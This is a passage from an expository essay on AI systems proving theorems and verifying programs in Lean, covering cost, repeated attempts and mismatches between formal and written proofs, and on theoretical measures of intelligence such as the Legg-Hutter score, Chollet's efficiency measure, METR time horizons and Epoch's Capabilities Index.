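Lean can also check that a program does what its specification requires. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of programs written in Rust. AI agents wrote the proofs in a median time of three minutes, for about a dollar each, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was the main obstacle for frontier models.

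Training data may have helped, because proofs of these theorems were already public for Verus, another verification tool. According to the paper, no Lean proofs existed for the models to recall, but a proof in another system can still supply the main idea, such as which property of the data each pass through a loop preserves. The developers also verify code for customers, where someone has to write each specification from scratch, and they say they don't yet know how well the result carries over to that work.

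Larger programs are harder to verify. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested their system, CoCo-Prover, and several rival systems under the same limits on five benchmarks. With its best models, CoCo-Prover solved every problem on two of the benchmarks, but at most 60.5% on Vero, whose theorems come from whole code repositories. A repository can contain thousands of statements to prove. Most are routine, but a few require a fact stated nowhere in the program or its specification, and a proof often fails without it.

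Termination proofs connect these tests most directly with the earlier rankings. Lean normally accepts a function that calls itself only with a proof that the calls always end. The usual method gives each call a position in an ordering without endless descent, and shows that every call leads only to calls in lower positions. The Ackermann function is a standard example:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
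- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Each call A(m, n) is assigned the ordinal ω · m + n. Every call on the right has either a smaller first number, or the same first number and a smaller second one. Its ordinal is therefore lower, so the calculation must end, although the second number can grow enormously before it does. The proof that Goodstein sequences end uses the same argument, with ε₀ in place of ω².

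Predicting whether a program stops is easier than proving it, since a system can get about half the answers right by tossing a coin. A prediction test also requires the organisers to know the answers. They can confirm that a program stops by running it, but they need a proof to confirm that it never stops, so the test has to leave out programs that nobody has settled. If systems must instead submit machine-checked proofs, guessing the answer isn't enough, and the organisers don't need to know it in advance.

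*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* reports that GPT-6 Astra, working inside the paper's system, completed a 28,600-line proof of "strong normalisation" for the calculus of constructions, a small language related to Lean's own logic. The theorem is that every program which obeys the language's typing rules finishes, in whatever order we carry out its steps. Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove this theorem, though logicians have known it for decades.

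### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The largest collection of AI-written mathematics is a set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI chose both the problems and what to publish, without fixed test rules, so we can't calculate a success rate comparable with the scores above.

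About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the release because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit.

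Outside checking has been slower. Kevin Buzzard, one of the mathematicians behind the *Annals* test, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and considered seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of results and labelled 19 as having a Lean version of the main result, but the labels don't show that the files pass Lean's checks or cover everything the manuscripts claim.

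Aryal ran a random sample of 96 of the collection's 524 Lean projects through Lean to study their proofs, which contained many unnecessary intermediate claims. Of the proofs studied, 40% would have been shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main human-written library. This is a fault of style that doesn't make a proof less valid.

A more serious problem is that a Lean proof may not match the manuscript it accompanies. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional but the Lean version omits this requirement, as its documentation states. An omission makes a theorem stronger if it removes an assumption and weaker if it removes part of the conclusion, so somebody has to read both versions to find out what Lean has checked.

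Even when the formal statement matches the original, the formal proof may differ from the original proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate an incorrect proof into Lean. The theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, is true, but their proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result as a valid proof of the theorem, even though the original proof was wrong.

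Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion, announced in September. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary review. Soon after the announcement, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the solution was 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and that nobody was publicly known to have read it all.

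Written proofs seem to need machine checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the checking tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived revision. A ranking by accepted Lean proofs therefore compares which theorems systems can establish, but is weak evidence of the quality of their papers.

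### Provability as a chance of success

An AI system may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, account for this by defining a system's *statistical provability* as the probability that its search finds an accepted proof within a given budget, averaged over some distribution of statements. A benchmark score estimates this average, usually from one attempt per statement.

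Epoch AI's further attempts with GPT-6 Astra show how much the probability can vary. These attempts often had larger budgets and different set-ups, so they don't count towards the official score.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

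If a system's true chance of solving problem 548 is one in three on each attempt, a single attempt usually fails, but three attempts produce a proof about 70% of the time. A developer who reports the best of many attempts can therefore get a much higher score without a better system.

The repeated attempts suggest that the small difference in official scores, two solutions against none, was not just luck. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. If the other four models had been as good at these two problems, they would very probably have solved them too.

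The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *LEAP* (2026) tested systems on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to write each proof in one go, solved none, even with 128 tries per problem. Several systems that break a problem into parts and use Lean's error messages to correct their proofs solved all twelve.

Baba and colleagues give a simple explanation for part of this effect. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. On average, one complete attempt in 1,024 will succeed. If the model instead proves two lemmas of five steps each, it needs about 32 attempts for each lemma, or 64 in total, plus the work of combining them. Lean can check each lemma separately, so the model never has to repeat a finished part. Real steps aren't independent and a useful lemma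 may be hard to find, but the reduction in attempts is large enough that splitting the proof would still help even if this estimate were quite inaccurate.

If each lemma in a chain uses the next one twice, a proof written out in full contains the eleventh lemma 1,024 times. According to upper bounds derived by Sonoda and colleagues, a system that learns to prove such a lemma once and reuse it can need exponentially fewer training examples.

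### What a proof costs

The two solutions in Epoch AI's benchmark run cost $465 together, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem, because the failed attempts used up their budgets. With the extra attempts included, five solutions cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. OpenAI reported a much lower cost for an earlier set of ten research results, roughly $2,000 for finding all ten solutions, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure seems to exclude the Lean proofs, which the model wrote afterwards.

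Even within a single experiment, the reported cost depends on what is counted. *h1* gives the cost of its PutnamBench run as $17.86 per problem if parallel attempts stop once one succeeds, and $20.99 if the full cost of continuing the search is included.

An average also doesn't show how much the problems vary. *LEVER* (2026) examined a published run that solved all of PutnamBench. The median problem outside the 150 most expensive took about 20 minutes, while one of the hardest took five and a half days. Because a few hopeless searches can use most of the money, *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) trains an agent to recognise them and stop early.

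If one system solves more problems than another but costs more, we can't rank them without deciding what a proof is worth. Yao and colleagues do this by giving each run one point for success and subtracting its cost times a constant. Suppose one system solves 90% of problems at an average of $10 per problem, and another solves 80% at $1. If a proof is worth $100, the first system earns $80 per problem after costs and the second earns $79. If a proof is worth $50, the ranking reverses, with the first earning $35 and the second $39.

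### The ceiling that Lean-based systems share

These differences disappear in a ranking by what is provable in principle. The same Lean kernel checks every system's proofs, and the tests allow only the three standard axioms. No system can get credit for a statement that doesn't follow from Lean's rules and those axioms, so they all have the same upper limit.

The logic of Lean, which limits what a system can prove in it, is stronger than ZFC. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of the version of Lean then in use has the same consistency strength as ZFC plus, for every n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist.

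With unlimited time, even a brute-force search reaches this ceiling, and so does a weak language model that guesses at random, provided that it gives every string a nonzero probability and its answers can be any length. Sonoda and colleagues make a similar point about finite budgets. For a single statement, the best chance of success that any possible prover could have is 1 if a proof exists within the budget and 0 otherwise. This number gives no information about a particular prover.

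Combining a model with Lean also removes one obstacle to applying Alexander's measure, which is that the model makes false statements. If we count only statements whose proofs Lean accepts, and everything provable in Lean is true, the combined system is truthful. With unlimited time and an exhaustive search, it would also prove everything provable in Lean. It would then have an ordinal level, but every other system of this kind would have the same one. The other ideal rankings would also tie these systems.

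We could break the tie by giving one system an additional axiom, which would raise its ceiling but probably not its score on the *Annals* test. The ten theorems without an accepted proof on 2 October all have published proofs, and ordinary mathematics rarely needs more than ZFC. Those proofs are almost certainly below the ceiling already, and the systems had not managed to write them in Lean.

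## Broader measures of intelligence and what they compare

Systems that share Lean's limit on what can be proved still differ in what they achieve, and broader measures of intelligence score those achievements. Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known theoretical measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

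### The Legg-Hutter measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices this and changes its guess.

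The rewards set the agent's goal, much as food does when a psychologist trains an animal. An agent can therefore get a score without understanding any language, whereas Alexander's agents must understand and obey an order to list what they know.

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose behaviour a program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, the same kind of complexity that Chaitin used for strings. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

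There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 next. An agent that expects the simpler pattern will do better on average if simple environments count for more.

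Two games adapted from their paper show how the sum works. Each has two buttons:

- *Alternation.* In round k, pressing a different button from the one before earns 2^(−k). Pressing the same button again earns nothing.
- *Slide.* One button rests at the bottom of a playground slide, which earns 2^(−k−4). The other climbs the slide, which earns nothing. In the next round the agent slides down whichever button it presses, and this earns 2^(−k).

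Agent P starts with the rest button. If that earns a reward, P keeps pressing it. Otherwise, P switches buttons every round. In Alternation, P earns 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to 1/2. In Slide, P rests forever and earns 1/32 + 1/64 + …, which adds up to 1/16. Agent Q ignores its rewards and always presses the climb button. It earns nothing in Alternation, but in Slide it earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which adds up to 1/3.

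Suppose the shortest program for Alternation has 3 bits and the shortest for Slide has 5. (Real programs would be longer.) P's score from these two games is 1/2 · 1/8 + 1/16 · 1/32, or about 0.064. The last column of the table shows the result if the two lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in Alternation | Reward in Slide | Score with lengths 3 and 5 | Score with lengths 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
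| P | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
| Q | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 | 0.042 |

The full score also adds the agent's results in all the other environments.

An agent's knowledge affects its score only through its actions. If Q knew every theorem of ZF but still pressed the same button every time, its score would not change. An agent can also score well without knowing much. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for little, and shows that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score by following a finite table of moves. Nobody knows how to write such a table, but an agent that had one would resemble the agent N, which ranks above ZF because it has memorised a single notation.

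Legg and Hutter compare several agents to show that the measure gives sensible results. An agent that acts at random does badly almost everywhere. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very well in one fairly complex environment but badly in the rest, so its score is low too. A simple learner that records which actions earned the most reward should beat both, because most environments have some pattern it can use. Remembering two rounds instead of one helps it in Alternation, and planning two rounds ahead helps it in Slide. Legg and Hutter leave open where people would rank, since the human brain is specialised for human senses and might do poorly in many unfamiliar environments.

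### What can be found out about the score

No program can compute K, so no program can compute the score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define randomness as having no pattern and accept that tests can only approximate this.

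A test of intelligence would have to use a finite sample of environments. It is usually hard to establish which of two complex agents has the higher score, even in theory.

The weights also determine which environments matter. Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest almost completely determine the score. The 100-bit threshold may be too low, because the small weights of a vast number of complex environments can add up. But the weights have a finite sum, so for any margin of error, however small, a finite set of environments determines every agent's score to within that margin. An agent that excelled only outside this set would score close to zero.

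### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Logicians fix the language by choosing a *reference machine*, a computer that can run any suitably encoded program. Changing the machine changes the complexity of every string by at most some fixed number of bits. But the Legg-Hutter measure halves an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity, so a change of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million.

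In the small example in the table above, P ranks above Q when Alternation has the shorter program and below Q when Slide does. Leike and Hutter prove that the full measure can change just as much.

For any agent that always begins with the same action, we can design an environment in which that action leads to "hell", where every reward is 0, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1. (In the paper's version, discounting keeps the total reward at most 1.) We can then choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. The agent now scores at most 0.001, while every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

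This applies even to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by definition gets the highest possible score on a given machine. An AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Conversely, every policy that a program can follow scores almost as high as possible on some machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes doing nothing.

To make doing nothing score so well, they use a machine that puts a lot of weight on a trap. The trap looks like an ordinary environment as long as the agent does nothing, but if the agent ever does anything else, it gets no more rewards. The best policy on this machine is to do nothing unless the rewards for doing nothing look extremely low. An agent that follows this policy never finds out whether the trap is real, because it would have to risk acting to find out.

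Sequence prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees the true sequence whatever it predicts, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor with poor initial expectations therefore makes some extra mistakes but eventually corrects itself.

One response would be to rule out unnatural machines by requiring that programs for a standard machine need only a short translator to run on the new one, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter reply that we would still have to choose the standard machine. Their own machines also need only short translators in some cases. If the trap keeps the agent to its policy whenever it can expect a reward above 1/1000, the standard machine's programs need at most 10 extra bits to run on theirs. A translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has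 a very short description.

Another response is to drop the weights and rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is the counterpart of ranking theories by inclusion. But Leike and Hutter show that it never ranks one agent above another. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, one environment reproduces that history and then rewards only the first agent's choice, and another rewards only the second's. Inclusion does rank some theories, since it puts Peano arithmetic below the same theory with an added axiom.

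The Legg-Hutter measure depends on the choice of machine, much as Chaitin's limit depends on the programming language. The dependence is more serious for the Legg-Hutter measure because changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, whereas a theory that proves more never has a lower Chaitin limit than a weaker one, whatever the language.

### A continuum from human level to the theoretical limit

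*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Legg and Hutter, uses the measure to describe how AI might develop beyond human level, with AIXI as the upper limit. The paper defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that does better than large groups of human experts in virtually every field. Its rough standard for such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

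They say their use of the score "is not literal". They argue that because the score is continuous, they don't need exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, only a large difference between the two. They calculate no scores, and they measure compute and benchmark results when they discuss actual progress.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI learns, so we should compare it with the whole method for training a language model rather than with a finished model. Alexander instead cuts off an agent's senses so that its knowledge stays fixed. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may not be what we care about in this one. One could restrict the tasks to those of human interest, but this would weaken many of the results about AIXI.

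They mention provability only as a limit, listing Gödel's incompleteness theorems with the speed of light and the halting problem as constraints on even a superintelligence. This is compatible with Alexander's results, since a superintelligence whose mathematical knowledge met his conditions would have an ordinal level, like any other agent that met them.

A continuous score means that agents can be ordered from weaker to stronger, but it doesn't establish where particular systems fall in that order. Leike and Hutter showed that the order also depends on the universal Turing machine used to define the score. The continuum is therefore best understood as an illustration of what "more intelligent" could mean in principle.

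### Agents that all score zero

Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, found a case in which the measure gives the same score to agents that perform very differently. Their version allows negative rewards, so the total reward from an environment can range from −1 to 1.

Every environment then has a mirror image, in which each reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards loses in the mirror image whatever it earns in the original environment. If the machine gives each environment and its mirror image the same complexity, these gains and losses cancel out and the agent scores 0.

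Alexander and Pedersen choose a machine with one exception, an environment called the Garden of Eden, which gives the agent a reward of 1 at the start and takes it away if the agent ever performs a forbidden action. On this machine, the Garden has a complexity of 1 bit and its mirror image has a complexity of 2 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. An agent that ignores its rewards therefore scores a quarter of its expected total reward in the Garden.

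Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of performing the forbidden action on each turn, and another has a 99% chance. After 100 turns, the probability that the first still has its reward is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the second, it is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The measure takes the limit over infinitely many turns, where both probabilities go to 0, so both agents score 0 even though the first is more likely to still have its reward after any finite number of turns.

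They address this with *hyperreal numbers*, which include the real numbers and also *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. We list each agent's score after one turn, after two turns and so on, and treat the infinite list as a single hyperreal number. One list counts as larger than another if it is larger on a decisive set of turns, and a fixed rule determines which sets are decisive. Alexander and Hibbard use the same kind of rule in one variant of Hibbard's measure. The more careful agent is ahead on every turn, so it ranks higher whichever rule we choose.

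The hyperreal score differs from the ordinary one by at most an infinitesimal, so it can break ties but never reverses the order of agents whose ordinary scores differ. Like the ordinary score, it depends on the reference machine.

Alexander and Pedersen argue that the careful agent is better, even though both agents are certain to lose the reward eventually. Their reason is that we never run an agent for ever, so someone who needs one for an unknown but finite number of turns should choose the careful one.

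A simpler remedy would be to discount later rewards. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one turn earlier, the agents can expect about 0.92 and 0.10 in the Garden, and the tie disappears. But Legg and Hutter avoided this because a fixed discount limits how far ahead an agent needs to plan, and for every such limit, some task requires planning further ahead.

The example also needs a very contrived machine. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that similar ties exist on familiar machines, but they say the sum is so hard to calculate that it is difficult to exhibit one. Until someone does, the example shows that agents with equal scores can perform differently, but not how often this happens.

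### Letting environments vote

Alexander had earlier proposed a way to compare two deterministic agents without giving either a score. It counts each deterministic environment as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. Since there are infinitely many votes, the method needs a rule for combining them.

As with the hyperreals, we need a rule about which sets are decisive, this time for sets of environments. The rule has to meet four conditions:

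- The empty set is not decisive.
- If we add environments to a decisive set, it stays decisive.
- The environments that two decisive sets have in common also form a decisive set.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is decisive.

A rule of this kind ranks every pair of agents, allowing ties, and the ranking is transitive. If A beats B in one decisive set of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share, and those shared environments also form a decisive set.

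One way to meet the conditions is to let a single environment decide every comparison. Alexander excludes this because a single deterministic environment is a poor test. Any agent's score in it can be matched by another agent that replays the same actions and ignores everything it observes. If only finitely many environments voted, a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow would leave such dictatorships as the only acceptable rules, but infinitely many voters allow others, though nobody can write one down.

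Votes don't depend on margins, so earning 10,000 more in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by noting that for every environment there is another that differs only in the size of its rewards. The method also needs no weights, so it doesn't require choosing a reference machine.

But the result depends on the choice of rule, much as it depended on the choice of weights. Suppose all computable environments with suitable rewards vote, and two agents act differently at some point after the same history. We can adapt Leike and Hutter's construction to get an environment in which the first agent wins, then vary what happens afterwards to get infinitely many. We can do the same for the second agent. For any infinite set of environments, some rule makes that set decisive, so either agent can win, depending on the rule. We can settle a comparison without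 knowing the rule only if we restrict the voting environments so that one agent wins in all but finitely many of them.

In return, Alexander can prove general facts about intelligence that he doubts anyone could prove about the Legg-Hutter measure. One concerns teams that act as their first member if the first observation is an even number and as their second member if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, then the first team is more intelligent too. This can fail for scores that depend on margins, because a member may get its high score from environments in which the team never uses it.

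The drawback is that every such team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members. The rule makes either the even environments or the odd ones decisive, so what the team does in the others has no effect. We would not expect this of a team that combines two specialists.

### Learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by performance alone. A developer can raise a system's skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or adding training data, so high skill may reflect the developer's effort. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill.

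For each task, his formula divides how much the system has to generalise beyond what it was given by the total prior knowledge and experience it uses. It then takes a weighted average over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult material, and both start with 100 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 100 units of experience and the other needs 1,100, the totals are 200 and 1,200, so the first is six times as efficient.

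The ordinal level treats prior knowledge in almost the opposite way. An agent has a high level as soon as its builder gives it a notation for a very large ordinal. Under Chollet's measure, that notation is prior knowledge, which counts against the agent and earns no credit for generalising. The agent that lists ZF's theorems by brute force and the skilled mathematician tie under every ideal ranking by provability. Chollet's measure could separate them, provided that the tasks reward finding proofs with limited experience.

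The formula defines its quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so it too is impossible to compute exactly and depends on a reference machine. Someone must also choose the range of tasks. Chollet recommends tasks that rely only on basic knowledge all people share, such as counting and recognising objects, so that we can compare machines with people fairly.

Chollet designed a test called ARC along these lines, and its successors are now common benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. As in tests of formal proof, the result can depend on the software around the model. Suppose a model scores 60% with the organisers' standard software and 90% with software that its developer wrote for it. Both figures are correct, but only the first is comparable with the scores of other models that used the standard software.

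### Time horizons and capability indices

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. The system's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours, or that it completes every shorter task. The horizon depends on the chosen success rate. Suppose system X has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. At 30 minutes its odds are 4 to 1, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. System Y has a 50% horizon of four hours, but its odds halve each time task length quadruples. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, shorter than X's, although its 50% horizon is longer.

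| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Y | 4 hours | 15 minutes |

Y ranks higher at 50% and X at 80%. Someone who can check results and try again may prefer Y, while someone who needs reliable work may prefer X.

The tasks matter too, because when a system completes nearly all of them, the results give little information about where its curve would fall. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

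Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks by giving each model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and finds the numbers that best fit the known results. The index can then compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues call such "benchmark stitching" a sound way to extrapolate capabilities across different models and tests.

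Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. The unit is also a convention. If the assumed curve is right, differences between models' capabilities are meaningful, which makes the index an interval scale in Stevens's sense. But the index is based on the assumption that one number per model explains its results. If one model is better at mathematics and another at writing, which one ranks higher depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

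### Where provability fits

We can include proof tests in most of these measures. In the Legg-Hutter measure, for example, an environment could show the agent a statement, run a proof checker on its reply and give a reward if the proof passes. Such an environment can check a proof that some program is an ordinal notation. But an environment has to be a program, and no program can recognise every true claim of this kind.

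The reward for proofs might also add very little to an agent's score. If the shortest program for this environment were 5,000 bits long, a perfect result would add at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which has about 1,500 zeros after the decimal point. Mathematical ability would affect the ranking only if it also helped in many simpler environments.

| Measure | What it idealises or assumes | Which pairs it ranks | Whether we can find the result | Comparison with provability |
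|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | Tests in every computable environment, weighted by a chosen machine | All, with ties | No program can compute the score | Covers far more than mathematics, but proofs count only if they earn rewards |
| Hyperreal version | The same, plus a rule about decisive turns | All, with fewer ties | Not in general | The same |
| Voting environments | Infinitely many voters and a rule nobody can write down | All, with ties | Only in special cases | One proof test has one vote among infinitely many |
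| Chollet's measure | Exact amounts of prior knowledge and experience, and a chosen range of tasks | All systems that can attempt the tasks | Only approximately | Penalises built-in knowledge, which provability rewards |
| Time horizon | Human time as the measure of difficulty, and a chosen success rate | Systems that METR has tested | Yes, within the range of the tasks | Uses finite tasks, while ideal provability has no deadline |
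| Capabilities Index | One number that explains all of a model's scores | Models with enough benchmark results | Yes, as an estimate | Can include proof tests among its benchmarks |

One advantage of the ideal rankings by provability over all of these measures is that they need no weights. If one theory includes another, it does so whichever environments, tasks or success rates we care about. The drawback is that the rankings compare only what the agents can prove, regardless of how long it takes them.

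### Whether there should be a single scale

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against any single scale of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, so one ability is often a fair guide to others. But AI systems can combine superhuman performance on some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. Much like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they deny that we can reduce it to one quantity without arbitrary choices. On their view, we can't conclude that a system lacks general intelligence because it makes a silly mistake, or that it has wider abilities because it does very well on one kind of test.

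In his work on voting environments, Alexander compared an agent with a copy that stops acting once its total reward reaches 1. If environments can punish agents, the copy avoids later losses but also gives up later gains. He concluded that which agent is more intelligent depends on how much risk we want to accept, and he suspects that intelligence has many other hidden parameters. The rule about decisive sets settles all of these parameters implicitly.

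Those who want a single scale can reply that a number can be useful without capturing everything. Legg and Hutter note that standard human intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, and that the results are stable and predict success at school. For machines, they want an absolute measure rather than ordinary IQ, because IQ only places a person within a population, and the population of machines keeps changing.

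Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a more practical approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They divided human cognition into ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. This makes the choices easy to see and dispute. One of the ten is the ability to store new information in long-term memory. A system that lacked only this could still score 90%, although it would be almost useless in many jobs.

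Genewein and colleagues describe the Legg-Hutter score as rising smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms. They also expect actual systems to have uneven abilities, perhaps far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Both can be true because an average can rise steadily while its components differ widely. Which of two systems ranks higher can then depend on how we weight the components.

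So the dispute is partly about whether reasonable changes to the weights would change the ranking. If one system is better than another at nearly everything people use such systems for, almost any sensible weighting will rank it higher, and a single number leaves out little. But when each system is much better at one game, as with P and Q, the number mainly reflects which game we gave more weight.
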